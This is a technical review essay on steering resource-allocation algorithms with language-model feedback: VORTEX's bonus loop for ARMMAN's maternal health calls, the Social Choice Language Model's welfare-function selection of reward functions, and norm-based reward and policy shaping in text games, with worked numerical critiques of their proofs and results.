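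2. The solver adds the bonuses to the task reward and calculates a schedule. It needs no modification, since it only sees a different reward.
3. A simulation runs the schedule and records the total task reward, without the bonuses, and each group's share of the calls.
4. A program, or a second request to a language model, compares both figures with those of the previous round and writes a comment.
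5. The comment goes at the end of the prompt, and the next round begins.

In an example from the paper, task utility falls from 82.4 to 80.7 between two rounds while coverage of the favoured group rises from 22.0% to 27.5%. The verbal feedback states both changes and recommends a larger bonus for patients under 25 and a smaller one for patients over 60.

Xiong and Tambe call such a comment a "text gradient". In ordinary gradient-based training, a program calculates which small change to each number would most improve the objective, then makes that change. Here the comment is supposed to indicate what to change, and Gemini makes the change.

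Each run produces one schedule. Managers who dislike it can describe the change they want, such as higher coverage even if efficiency falls, and start another run with that feedback. This would give them a real say over the trade-off, because they would be judging results. The reported experiments, however, used preset preferences and a simulated programme, so they don't show how managers would use feedback.

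### Eight hundred simulated mothers

The main experiment simulated 800 mothers, with 100 for each combination of income, education and age. The programme could make 400 calls a week, enough to reach a far larger share of the mothers than ARMMAN's staff can. Xiong and Tambe ran 50 independent trials of each experiment and tested six preferences, one for each level of the three features.

The median task reward was about 432 without a preference, and every preference lowered it. In this experiment, low-income mothers' share of the calls rose from 22% to 75%.

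The appendix lists how likely each type of mother is to engage with and without a call, which is enough to calculate the best long-run schedule for any set of bonuses. If the number of calls only has to average 400 a week, the best schedule without a preference yields a reward of 433 a week and gives low-income mothers 22% of the calls. Both figures closely match the published ones. The next table extends the calculation to larger bonuses. The gap is how much larger the bonus is for a low-income mother than for a high-income one, and the last column shows how far the weekly number of engaged women falls from about 455.

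| Gap between the bonuses | Calls to low-income mothers | Engaged women given up |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.021 | 22% | 0 |
| 0.021 to 0.047 | 36% | 1.9 |
| 0.047 to 0.060 | 39% | 2.9 |
| 0.060 to 0.079 | 50% | 7.2 |
| 0.079 to 0.095 | 53% | 8.8 |
| 0.095 to 0.129 | 75% | 22.7 |

In the 75% row, which matches the published coverage, the weekly task reward is about 419, a loss of 3%. This percentage understates the loss, because the reward includes 0.2 for every disengaged mother and so can never fall below 160. The number of engaged mothers falls by 5%. About 156 mothers would be engaged without any calls, so the calls add about 299, and following the preference loses nearly 8% of that effect.

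Most of this loss comes from the last step. Going from 22% to 50% loses about seven engaged women, while going from 50% to 75% loses another 15 or 16. A manager might accept the first trade-off but refuse the second.

### Where the weight went

The 75% came from a request to "slightly prefer" low-income mothers, but that wording may have had little effect on the result. The paper's general template asks for "slightly higher coverage", but the template for the health programme leaves out "slightly". The health template has slots for the favoured group and its baseline coverage, which is the group's share of the calls when no preference is given. The rest of the instructions are fixed, so a manager who asked for a strong preference would have produced the same prompt.

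The health template contains the 50% target, along with an instruction to raise the group's coverage above its baseline. If an even split is the preferred distribution, the published result of 75% isn't Pareto-optimal, because an even split would match the target and keep about 15 more women engaged. The result can be Pareto-optimal only if the preference is for as many calls to low-income mothers as possible, which is hard to reconcile with either "slightly" or 50%. The template makes even less sense for the preference for high-income mothers, who started with 78% of the calls, because no schedule can raise their share above 78% and also bring it closer to 50%.

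Within the suggested range of −0.02 to +0.02, the largest gap between the bonuses for low-income and high-income mothers is 0.04. According to the table, that gap would give low-income mothers 36% of the calls, and reaching 75% takes a gap of at least 0.095. Gemini may have gone outside the range, the program may have added up bonuses from successive rounds, or the simulation may have differed from its description. In any case, keeping the bonuses within the range would have limited the loss to about two engaged women a week.

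The only published run log comes from a run that favoured older mothers. It begins as follows:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for older mothers | none | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Bonus for younger mothers | none | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Calls to older mothers | 47.6% | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| Total task reward | 8,574 | 8,511 | 8,496.8 |

The feedback after each round contains both a statement that the 50% target was reached and a recommendation to give older mothers a larger bonus "to reach 50% coverage". Gemini returned the same bonuses in round 2. Following the recommendation would probably have moved coverage further past the target and reduced task reward further.

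The log also gives an idea of how noisy the results are. The bonuses didn't change, so an exact solver would have produced the same schedule in both rounds, yet the total reward fell by 14.2 and coverage rose by 0.7 points. Those differences look like chance in the simulation, but Gemini receives them as changes to act on. The totals correspond to about 20 weeks of calls, and chance alone can move them by tens of units, so even the fall of 63 in round 1 may be partly luck.

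The long-run calculation fits the log less well than it fits the income results. It gives older mothers a starting share of 39%, compared with 47.6% in the log, although its figure after the bonus, 53%, is close. The program behind the log may therefore have used a different horizon or discount, and the thresholds in the table are approximate.

A second simulated domain shows how much the range of bonuses matters. Rangers can patrol 100 of a national park's 400 areas each week for a year. The areas are of four types, defined by animal density and difficulty of access. An area earns 0.9 when secure and 0.1 when at risk. By the same long-run calculation, nearly all the value comes from sending rangers to at-risk areas, and high-density areas get 46% of the patrols. A bonus for high-density areas moves no patrols until it reaches about 0.42, so a range of ±0.02, which can change the schedule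 in the health programme, would have no effect here.

The designer of the loop chooses the target, the range of bonuses, and a rule for when to request more in the feedback. Together with the scale of the task reward, these choices act as a weight and determine how many engaged women the programme gives up. They are harder to find than a weight in a formula, because a manager would have to read the prompt and then simulate the programme to learn their effect.

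### What the convergence theorem assumes

According to Xiong and Tambe's main theorem, if Gemini's reading of the preference corresponds to some weight $\lambda$ and three assumptions hold, the bonuses almost surely converge to a stationary point as the loop runs indefinitely. At that point, the gradient of $J_\lambda$ is zero. Under the theorem, the schedule there is also Pareto-optimal.

The first assumption is that the solver always finds the best schedule, which is unrealistic for restless bandits in general. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022) note in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* that finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. They use the Whittle index, an approximation that usually comes close to the optimum. It seems to come very close in this simulation,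 since the long-run calculation gives an upper limit of about 433 a week and the published median is about 432. Solver error is therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

The second assumption is that the divergence $C$ is convex in the distribution of calls. The divergences in question are convex, but convexity isn't enough for the proof. Xiong and Tambe use it to ensure that gradients exist, but total variation, one of their examples, has no gradient where a group's share equals its target. Convexity in the distribution of calls also doesn't make $J_\lambda$ well behaved as a function of the bonuses that the loop adjusts.

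The third assumption, which Xiong and Tambe call the most critical, is that the verbal feedback provides an unbiased estimate of the gradient, or one with limited bias. The proof uses only the unbiased version. It also requires the steps to shrink over time at a suitable rate, but Gemini writes six new numbers each round and nothing controls how much they change. Xiong and Tambe support the assumption about bias by pointing to the structured comparison between rounds, but they don't measure whether it holds.

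The paper's own log is evidence against this claim. Older mothers already had more than their target share, but the feedback recommended a larger bonus. A smaller one would have brought coverage closer to 50% and could not have lowered the expected task reward. One log can't establish a general bias, but this error comes from the wording of the recommendation rather than from chance, so averaging over many rounds wouldn't remove it.

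Research on a different use of text gradients also gives reason for doubt. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied methods that improve a prompt by having a language model criticise its answers and rewrite the prompt. They deliberately marked the answers against wrong solutions, which should have led to much worse prompts if the criticism worked like a gradient. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy did not fall significantly on three sets of questions. Even 100 rounds of training on wrong solutions didn't teach the model to reproduce them.

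Melcer and colleagues suspect that the rewriting mostly adds general advice, such as "reason step by step", and seldom uses anything learned from individual questions. In one case, a mistaken criticism led to a prompt that nearly forbade the answer "unknown", which raised the score because "unknown" was rarely correct. Their tests could have missed small effects. Setting six bonuses is also a much narrower task than rewriting a prompt, so Gemini may well follow a plain instruction to raise a number.

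Researchers could easily test whether the verbal feedback in VORTEX works as a gradient, because the programme is simulated. They could change each bonus slightly, run the simulation many times to see how coverage and task reward respond, and compare the best direction of change with the change Gemini makes. They could also reverse the coverage figures in the feedback. If Gemini's bonuses didn't reverse too, the feedback would not be working as a gradient.

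### An envelope theorem applied to the wrong total

Even if the feedback were perfect, the proof would still need to show how task utility responds to the bonuses. Xiong and Tambe use the envelope theorem for this. It states that when a parameter of an objective changes slightly, the best achievable value changes as though the decision had stayed the same. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the formula holds for any set of choices wherever the best value is differentiable, so discrete call schedules are not an obstacle.

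The solver maximises the combined return, which is the task reward plus the bonuses. Write $V$ for its best value and $N(z)$ for the expected number of calls to group $z$. The envelope theorem gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial R_h(z)} = N(z)$$

because each call to the group earns a little more. Xiong and Tambe assign this derivative to the task utility $U$ alone. But $U$ is what remains of $V$ after subtracting the bonuses, $U = V - \sum_{z'} R_h(z')\,N(z')$, so the correct derivative is

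$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial R_h(z)} = -\sum_{z'} R_h(z')\,\frac{\partial N(z')}{\partial R_h(z)}$$

wherever these derivatives exist. The $N(z)$ has cancelled. Bonuses affect task utility only by changing who gets a call.

In the programme with two groups, all 100 calls go to group A when there is no bonus, and 60 people are engaged. Adding a bonus of 0.01 for each call to A raises the combined return by 1 but changes neither the calls nor the number of people engaged. Xiong and Tambe's formula counts the extra 1 as task utility. Followed literally, it would favour ever larger bonuses for the groups that already get the most calls, even though no bonus can raise task utility above the level the solver reaches without one.

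### Schedules that change in jumps

The corrected formula also has a problem, as the table of bonus gaps shows. The schedule stays the same between 0.060 and 0.079, then changes abruptly just above 0.079. This happens because a finite population has finitely many deterministic schedules, and the best one remains best until a bonus crosses a threshold. Task utility and coverage are therefore *piecewise constant* in the bonuses, with sudden jumps at the thresholds.

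Researchers who train prediction models through an optimiser know this difficulty well. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) describes the solution of a linear program as a discontinuous, piecewise constant function of its costs, and *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) notes that its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Xiong and Tambe instead assume in their proof that the optimal schedule satisfies a smooth first-order condition, from which they derive an unspecified "sensitivity factor" for how coverage responds to a bonus. That factor is zero where the solution is constant and doesn't exist where the solution jumps.

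Convergence to a stationary point then means very little, because almost every set of bonuses is a stationary point. The loop could stop after its first round, or leave the bonuses at zero, and still satisfy that part of the theorem. The theorem also concludes that a stationary point gives a Pareto-optimal schedule, which is false. For example, with a gap of 0.10, low-income mothers get 75% of the calls and the gradient is zero, but if the preferred distribution is an even split, a gap of 0.07 is better on both aims.

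Part of this argument would fail even for a smooth objective. The proof assumes that a stationary point is a local maximum, although it can also be a minimum or neither. It then concludes that no other bonuses could be better on both aims, which follows only if the point is a global maximum, not just a local one.

### What smoothing would repair

Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, had already dealt with jumps of this kind in linear programs. They subtract a small multiple of the squared size of the decision from the objective, so that the best decision changes gradually with the rewards. They also prove a limit on how much this can lower the original objective.

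In the two-group programme, let each person have a probability of getting a call, and subtract 0.05 times the sum of the squared probabilities from the total. The best number of calls to group B, for a bonus $b$ between 0 and 0.2, becomes

$$n = 50 + 500\,(b - 0.1)$$

A bonus of 0.05 now gives group B 25 calls, 0.1 gives it 50 and 0.15 gives it 75. Without smoothing, B would jump from no calls to all 100 over the same range of bonuses. However, the smoothed schedule isn't quite the best one for the task. If the multiple is 0.1 instead of 0.05, B gets 25 calls even without a bonus, so 2.5 fewer people are engaged although nobody has stated a preference.

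Wang and colleagues used a similar fix on ARMMAN's problem. Choosing the mothers with the highest Whittle indices is an all-or-nothing rule, so during training they replaced it with a soft version that gives each mother a probability of being chosen. Tambe is an author of both of these earlier papers and of *VORTEX*, so his group already had suitable tools. But using them to choose the calls would break the promise to leave the solver unmodified. If the programme smoothed only while searching for bonuses and then returned to the strict rule, the final schedule could again change abruptly.

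Smoothing doesn't always produce a useful gradient either. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) shows that smoothed linear programs can still have the same solution across large regions, so the gradient there is zero. In the two-group programme, the gradient is zero when the bonus is below 0 or above 0.2.

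In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) prove a sounder theorem for problems with this structure, where a designer adjusts a reward while an agent optimises for it. They add a small reward for randomness, which makes the agent's best policy unique and gives the designer a usable gradient. They then gradually withdraw this extra reward and prove that the process reaches a stationary point of the original problem. Their gradient comes from sampled transitions and rewards, not from written comments, and they don't claim that the stationary point is the best available. Halving the permitted error, which they measure by the squared gradient, also multiplies their bound on the number of samples by about 1,000.

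With a result like this, VORTEX's proof could use an actual gradient. It would still need evidence that Gemini's comments approximate that gradient, and a reason to think that the stationary point is a good one. The choice of $\lambda$ would also remain open, because smoothing makes the schedule respond gradually to changes in this weight but doesn't identify the weight the manager wants.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the proof

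The simulations show that small per-call bonuses can redirect an existing solver towards a named group, and Xiong and Tambe report a shift towards the favoured group for all six preferences. The low-income result is also easy to believe because the published probabilities reproduce it, and neither finding depends on the loop converging.

Xiong and Tambe also compared VORTEX with the Decision-Language Model, which replaces the task reward with a new function. Both methods ran for five rounds with the preference for low-income mothers. VORTEX lost some task utility at first and then stayed stable while coverage rose steadily. The Decision-Language Model's results swung from round to round, and its coverage peaked when its task utility collapsed. This supports keeping the task reward in the sum. It is weaker evidence for verbal feedback, because the methods differ in both reward and feedback,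 and the Decision-Language Model's feedback contains no figure for total engagement. To isolate the effect of verbal feedback, Xiong and Tambe could have run VORTEX with the same task reward and bonuses but no comments between rounds.

They could also have compared Gemini with a very simple program. For a preference about income, the balance between the two groups depends only on the gap between their bonuses. By the long-run calculation, a program that starts with no gap and widens it by 0.01 each round would reach an even split in six rounds and stop there, with about seven fewer engaged women a week. A manager would have to choose the 50% target, as with the published prompt.

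## Several preferences at once and people the instruction does not mention

A health worker might ask ARMMAN's programme to "prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". A call to a low-income mother serves both aims only if she is also older, so someone has to decide how to divide the calls between the two groups. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2025) call each aim a *clause*. In their method, the Social Choice Language Model, a language model writes candidate reward functions, and a formula that the user selects determines which one is used. They first presented the method at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024.

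Even the word "and" is ambiguous in a preference for low-income and older mothers. Let $l$ equal 1 for low-income mothers and $o$ equal 1 for older mothers, with each equal to 0 otherwise. The reward $s \cdot l \cdot o$ counts engagement only from mothers who are both, so it excludes young, low-income mothers. The reward $s \cdot l + s \cdot o$ counts engagement from either group, and counts it twice for mothers in both. One published prompt asks for a focus on young mothers and also on those with low education. Its two candidate functions have misplaced brackets, but both seem to reward only mothers who are young and have little schooling.

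### Where the extra calls come from

The number of calls is fixed, so giving a favoured group more calls means giving other people fewer. Suppose a new reward moves 30 calls from high-income to low-income mothers. If 60% of the mothers who lose a call are highly educated, but only 20% of those who gain one are, highly educated mothers lose 18 calls and gain 6, even though the instruction mentioned only income.

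Verma and colleagues found this effect when they gave the instruction "Prioritize agents with low income" to the Decision-Language Model, in which the language model also picks the final function. Low-income mothers benefited, but the benefit to highly educated mothers fell. A health worker who checked only the results by income would not have noticed that drop.

A generated reward function can also harm people by leaving them out. When instructed to focus on high education, Gemini Pro chose a function that rewards engagement only from graduates, excluding even postgraduates. Graduates accounted for about 3% of all engagement in that simulation, so there were probably fewer of them than there were weekly calls. Every other mother had a Whittle index of zero, so the solver could not prioritize those whom a call would help most. Keeping the task reward in the sum, as VORTEX does, avoids this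 problem.

Some reward functions favour the wrong people altogether. For the instruction "Focus on the young mothers by age", the published function rewards mothers who left school between the sixth and ninth grades, whatever their age. In a milder example from Kim and colleagues, a model asked to favour young and elderly mothers also added a bonus for low income.

### A score for each clause

The Social Choice Language Model separates writing reward functions from choosing one:

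1. **Generating candidates.** Gemini Pro writes four reward functions in each of five rounds, using the Decision-Language Model's loop. All 20 candidates stay in the pool.
2. **Scoring.** For each clause, a program obtains a separate reward function that expresses that clause alone. It then simulates every candidate's schedule, adds up the reward under the clause's function, and calculates the percentage change from the schedule under the original reward, $R(s) = s$.
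3. **Choosing.** A *social welfare function*, a formula that combines the interests of several parties into one number, combines each candidate's scores. The candidate with the highest result wins.

Social welfare functions usually combine the interests of people, but here each clause acts as a voter and the reward functions are the options. Verma and colleagues use a family of formulas called generalised $p$-means. For positive scores $s_1, \dots, s_\ell$,

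$$f_p(s_1, \dots, s_\ell) = \left(\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$, the formula is the ordinary average, which gives the *utilitarian* rule of picking the candidate with the largest sum of scores. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which gives the *Nash* rule of picking the candidate with the largest product of scores. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score, which gives the *egalitarian* rule of picking the candidate whose lowest score is highest.

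The table shows the rules applied to three invented reward functions. A score of 100 means a group benefits as much as it did without any preference.

| Reward function | Low-income mothers | Older mothers | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 190 | 60 | **250** | 11,400 | 60 |
| Y | 140 | 100 | 240 | **14,000** | 100 |
| Z | 112 | 110 | 222 | 12,320 | **110** |

All three functions are Pareto-optimal within this pool, and each rule picks a different one. The utilitarian rule picks X, which cuts the benefit to older mothers by 40% even though the instruction was to prioritize them. The Nash rule picks Y, which leaves the benefit to older mothers unchanged. The egalitarian rule picks the third function, the only one that helps both groups.

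The Nash result also depends on where the scale starts. Measured as percentage changes, the scores are +90 and −40 for X, +40 and 0 for Y, and +12 and +10 for Z. The products are −3,600, 0 and 120, so Z wins instead of Y. A function that cut both groups' benefit by 20% would beat all three, because its two negative scores multiply to 400. The Nash rule therefore needs positive scores, such as those in the table. Changing the scale does not change which function has the highest sum or which has the highest minimum score.

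### Total utility as one more clause

A user who worries that a preference will reduce overall performance can add a clause that names no group, such as "maximise the total generated utility". The program then scores each candidate by the total number of weeks in which mothers are engaged. This brings the task reward back into the decision as one criterion among several.

How much that voter counts depends on its scale. Verma and colleagues rescale the total-utility scores so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1, but they leave the priority scores as fractional changes. Suppose X, Y and Z keep 94%, 97% and 99% of total utility, which become 0, 0.6 and 1 after rescaling. Adding the priority scores gives

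$$X: 0.9 - 0.4 + 0 = 0.5 \qquad Y: 0.4 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.0 \qquad Z: 0.12 + 0.10 + 1 = 1.22$$

and the utilitarian rule now picks Z. If the program had used 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99 directly, X would still have won, with 1.44. Rescaling turned a difference of five percentage points into a full unit, twice the 50-point gap between older mothers' scores under X and Z.

The weight also depends on which functions are in the pool. If the pool gains a fourth function that helps neither group and keeps only 80% of total utility, that function scores 0 and can't win, but it stretches the scale. The totals for X, Y and Z become about 1.24, 1.29 and 1.22, so adding it makes Y win. A fixed scale, such as the percentage of the original total, would prevent this.

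Users can also protect unnamed groups by adding a clause such as "do not change the utility distribution for education". The program then compares how engagement is divided across education levels before and after, using the *earth mover's distance*, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other.

### Results from simulated programmes

Verma and colleagues simulated 12-week programmes, each with 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week. They combined high or low income, education and age into 12 two-clause instructions and ran each on 15 instances, for 180 cases in total. The mothers' features and their listening rates without calls came from ARMMAN's records. Real calls were too rare to give reliable estimates of their effects, so the researchers generated these artificially.

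To evaluate a schedule, they defined "low" and "high" as the most extreme band of each feature and measured how much engagement in that band changed. The next table shows the average sum of the two groups' changes and the average of the smaller of the two.

| Method | Sum of changes | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| The same, with more guidance in the prompt | +4.3% | −5.0% |
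| External rule, simulated scores, utilitarian | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| External rule, simulated scores, Nash | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| External rule, simulated scores, egalitarian | +11.5% | +2.1% |
| External rule, language model's scores, utilitarian | +8.7% | −6.5% |
| External rule, language model's scores, Nash | −0.7% | −9.9% |

With simulated scores, the external rule clearly did better for both groups. In a version that needs less computation, the language model rates each candidate from 1 to 5 on each clause. The paper describes this version as better than all the baselines, but the last two rows don't support that. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the simulated scores. A fairer test of the external rule would have been to give the language model those scores and let it choose.

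The results also depend on who counts as "low income". When the term covered the three lowest of the seven income brackets, and the other features were grouped in the same way, no method produced a combined gain for the favoured groups. The best result was −0.4%, from the egalitarian rule with simulated scores, and the Decision-Language Model's was −8.7%. An external rule can only choose among the functions in the pool, and many of those seem to have favoured one narrow band at the expense of the bands next to it.

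Verma and colleagues then tested the extra clauses with the utilitarian rule, adding six instructions that had a single priority. A dash marks a figure they did not report.

| Who chooses, and on what | Favoured groups | Unintended shift | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, priorities only | +6.8% | 0.302 | −6.2% |
| Language model, plus "avoid shifts" | −0.3% | 0.276 | – |
| Language model, plus total utility | +3.4% | – | −5.7% |
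| External rule, priorities only | +13.1% | 0.316 | −5.4% |
| External rule, plus "avoid shifts" | +15.4% | 0.099 | – |
| External rule, plus total utility | +8.9% | – | −3.9% |
| External rule, plus both | +11.5% | – | −3.9% |

Asking the language model to avoid unintended shifts eliminated the favoured groups' gain and barely reduced the shifts. Adding the same request as a clause for the external rule cut the unintended shift by more than two-thirds, the strongest result in the paper.

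The rise from 13.1% to 15.4% that also occurred needs a different explanation. Even without the extra clause, the utilitarian rule picks the candidate with the highest total priority score, so no other candidate in the same pool can have a higher total. The rise must come from chance or from the difference between the scores used to choose candidates and the measure used for evaluation. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.9, so chance is a real possibility.

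The total-utility clause recovered about 1.5 percentage points of total utility but reduced the favoured groups' gain by 4.3 points. In a second set of simulations with entirely artificial data, the clause reduced the loss of total utility from 2.8% to 0.6% and the favoured groups' gain rose, so the trade-off varies with the population. Nobody chose the loss of 3.9%, and a manager who could accept at most 2% would need to set a minimum for task utility, because a clause only makes reward functions with large losses less likely to be selected.

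### How much noisy scores can cost

Simulated scores contain errors, and Verma and colleagues prove a limit on how much harm these errors can do. Let $s(R)$ be the true scores of a candidate $R$ and $\tilde{s}(R)$ the measured ones. Assume that for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, every measured score lies between $\alpha$ and $1/\alpha$ times the true score. With $\alpha = 0.9$, each measured score is between 90% and about 111% of the true one.

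The proof uses two properties of $p$-means. Raising a score never lowers the mean, and multiplying all the scores by a number multiplies the mean by the same number. Let $R^*$ be the truly best candidate and $\tilde{R}$ the one that wins on the measured scores. Then:

1. The true scores of $\tilde{R}$ are at least $\alpha$ times its measured scores, so $f_p(s(\tilde{R})) \ge \alpha\, f_p(\tilde{s}(\tilde{R}))$.
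2. $\tilde{R}$ won, so $f_p(\tilde{s}(\tilde{R})) \ge f_p(\tilde{s}(R^*))$.
3. The measured scores of $R^*$ are at least $\alpha$ times its true scores, so $f_p(\tilde{s}(R^*)) \ge \alpha\, f_p(s(R^*))$.

Together these give

$$f_p(s(\tilde{R})) \ge \alpha^2 f_p(s(R^*))$$

The *relative regret*, the fraction of the best achievable value that the program loses, is therefore at most $1 - \alpha^2$, or 0.19 at $\alpha = 0.9$. This bound can't be any tighter, because if one candidate truly scores 100 on every clause and another scores 81, both can have measured scores of 90, and the program may pick the worse one.

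A loss of 19% is large compared with the gains in these experiments. If the best candidate averages 110 on the scale where 100 means no change, the proof guarantees only that the chosen one averages at least about 89, which is worse than having no preference. The proof also requires positive scores. It doesn't cover percentage changes, because no positive $\alpha$ can turn a true change of +1% into a measured change of −1%.

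The bound also doesn't help much when the scorer misinterprets a clause. If its function for "young mothers" rewards a level of schooling, the simulation can measure the wrong quantity very precisely, and nobody knows how small $\alpha$ would have to be to account for the error.

### Who picks the rule and the clauses

Moving the choice out of the language model still leaves a value judgment to make. The scores of X, Y and Z don't change with the rule, and someone has to decide whether a large gain for poor mothers justifies a loss for older ones. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) cites the standard point from welfare economics that any specific social welfare function requires value judgments.

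The outcome depends on the list of clauses as much as on the rule. If a user adds a second clause that favours older mothers in different words, the sums in the first example become 310 for X, 340 for Y and 332 for Z, and the utilitarian winner changes from X to Y. The egalitarian winner stays the same, because repeating a score doesn't change the lowest one. Verma and colleagues suggest extending the method to instructions from several users, but the utilitarian rule would then favour whoever submits the most clauses. They also let users weight clauses, but then someone has to supply the numbers that the ordinary-language instruction was meant to make unnecessary.

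The "avoid shifts" clause also rests on a judgment that the distribution under the original reward should be preserved. If that reward gave few calls to mothers with little schooling, giving them more would count as an unintended shift, just as giving them fewer would.

These objections apply at least as strongly when a language model chooses. The model also has to weigh the groups against each other, and the user can't see how it does so. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that when an instruction leaves a trade-off open, every model tested brings its own default attitude to risk. A model's choices can also change for reasons that shouldn't affect a programme's priorities. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), where language models distributed work among a group of smaller models, limiting the length of their output made them favour efficiency over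 equality even more, while threats or temptations in the prompt pushed them towards equality.

Stating a principle does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on allocation and matching problems. The models often picked options that failed the standard of fairness or stability they seemed to be aiming for, even when they only had to check a list of possible answers. Newer models may do better, but ordinary code can choose the largest of 20 sums without a language model.

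Learning a reward from people's comparisons also requires a rule for combining their preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that when people disagree, the standard fitting method ranks answers as the Borda voting rule would, by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative. Developers who use this method have adopted a voting rule, perhaps without knowing it, whereas an explicit formula at least gives people a rule they can see and dispute.

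To make the choice of rule easier, *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) computes a small set of policies that includes a good one for every $p$-mean. The algorithm starts with the best policy near the egalitarian end. It raises $p$ until that policy may fall below a required fraction of the best achievable value, adds the best policy for the new $p$, and repeats this up to $p = 1$. In a simulation based on ARMMAN's programme, one policy achieved at least 92.4% of the best value under every rule, and a set of two achieved at least 98.2%. In a simulation of disaster relief, a single policy achieved only 70.6%.

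A policy can reach a high percentage of the best possible value and still serve some groups much worse than others. In the first example, X reaches 90% under the Nash rule's $p$-mean, although older mothers lose 40% of their benefit. Decision-makers therefore need to see what each policy does to each group. *PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a demonstration tool that shows health workers how a generated reward changes the outcomes of different demographic groups.

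Mothers in the programme, like health workers, have a stake in the result. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes that stakeholders decide collectively on a system's objectives and metrics, or at least rule out the options they find unacceptable. Mothers who stand to lose calls could then object to a schedule like X before it took effect, even if no instruction mentions them. The organisers would still have to choose a voting rule and decide who may vote.

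## Social and moral norms as a second reward

When a manager asks for more calls to older mothers, the request applies to one programme, and the manager can withdraw it next month. A norm such as "do not steal" applies to every task without being repeated, and it is supposed to hold even when the operator would gain from breaking it. It also belongs to a community, so there is no single person to ask what it means in a doubtful case.

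A developer can train one model to recognise wrongdoing and reuse it across many tasks, whereas each new instruction needs a new reward. The model usually judges a single action from a text description, so the designer doesn't have to supply a target distribution. Someone still has to decide how much task performance the agent may give up to avoid stealing.

Most of the experiments use text games, in which the agent reads a description of its surroundings and chooses a command such as "open the window". A language model can judge these commands directly. The games also reward bad behaviour quite often. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) examined expert walkthroughs of 25 commercial games and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

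### Changing the choice instead of the reward

A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the judging model objects to an action. *Policy shaping* leaves the reward alone and changes the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed it in 2013 as a way to use human feedback. A person's approval then counts as advice about which action to take, and the agent doesn't add it to its reward. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) gives the rule as

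$$\Pr(a) = \frac{\Pr_q(a)\,\Pr_c(a)}{\sum_{a'} \Pr_q(a')\,\Pr_c(a')}$$

where $\Pr_q$ comes from the agent's own experience and $\Pr_c$ from the critic. Suppose the parcel robot's experience gives the short cut a probability of 0.8 and the detour 0.2, while the critic gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.08 and 0.18. Dividing each by their sum, 0.26, gives the short cut a probability of 0.31 and the detour 0.69.

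Policy shaping is worse than a penalty at making an agent plan ahead. A robot trained with a large enough penalty on the flowers learns that the detour is better from the gate. A robot trained without the penalty and then forbidden to enter the flower bed still walks to the edge of the bed, where it estimates the value of entering at $10 \times 0.9 = 9$ and of going back to the gate at $0.9 \times 8.1 = 7.29$. Because it can't enter, it may go back to the gate, where it again estimates that the short cut is better, and repeat this forever.

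Applying the ban during training solves the problem only if the learning rule accounts for the ban. Standard Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, assumes that the agent will take the highest-valued action at the next step. Unless the designer excludes forbidden actions from that calculation, the estimates at the gate stay too high.

Policy shaping is easier to change than a penalty because a developer can apply it to a trained agent and adjust its strength at any time, whereas a new penalty requires retraining. However, the judging model then has to assess every available action at every step while the agent is in use. Used during training, policy shaping can also prevent some of the harm that an agent would otherwise have to cause before it could learn from a penalty.

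A penalty makes the trade-off easier to interpret than a critic's probability does, because only the penalty is in the same units as the task reward. How a probability of 0.1 affects the task depends on how strongly the agent favours the action and on what happens afterwards.

### A judge trained on a comic strip

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) took its norms from *Goofus & Gallant*, an educational comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. A classifier trained on descriptions of their actions had reached up to 90% accuracy on the comic and about 84% on two other collections of text. For any description, it returns two scores, $L_{\text{norm}}$ for acceptable behaviour and $L_{\neg\text{norm}}$ for unacceptable behaviour.

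The researchers built three small text worlds. In the first, a child gets ready for a game and can help or annoy teammates on the way. In the second, a superhero can stop a bank robbery by a short violent route or a longer peaceful one. In the third, a post-office clerk earns reward for stamping forms and loses the chance to earn some of it by helping customers. They tested two rewards,

$$R = R_{\text{env}} \times L_{\text{norm}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R = R_{\text{env}} \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}})$$

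and a form of policy shaping that multiplies the agent's raw score for each action by $L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}}$.

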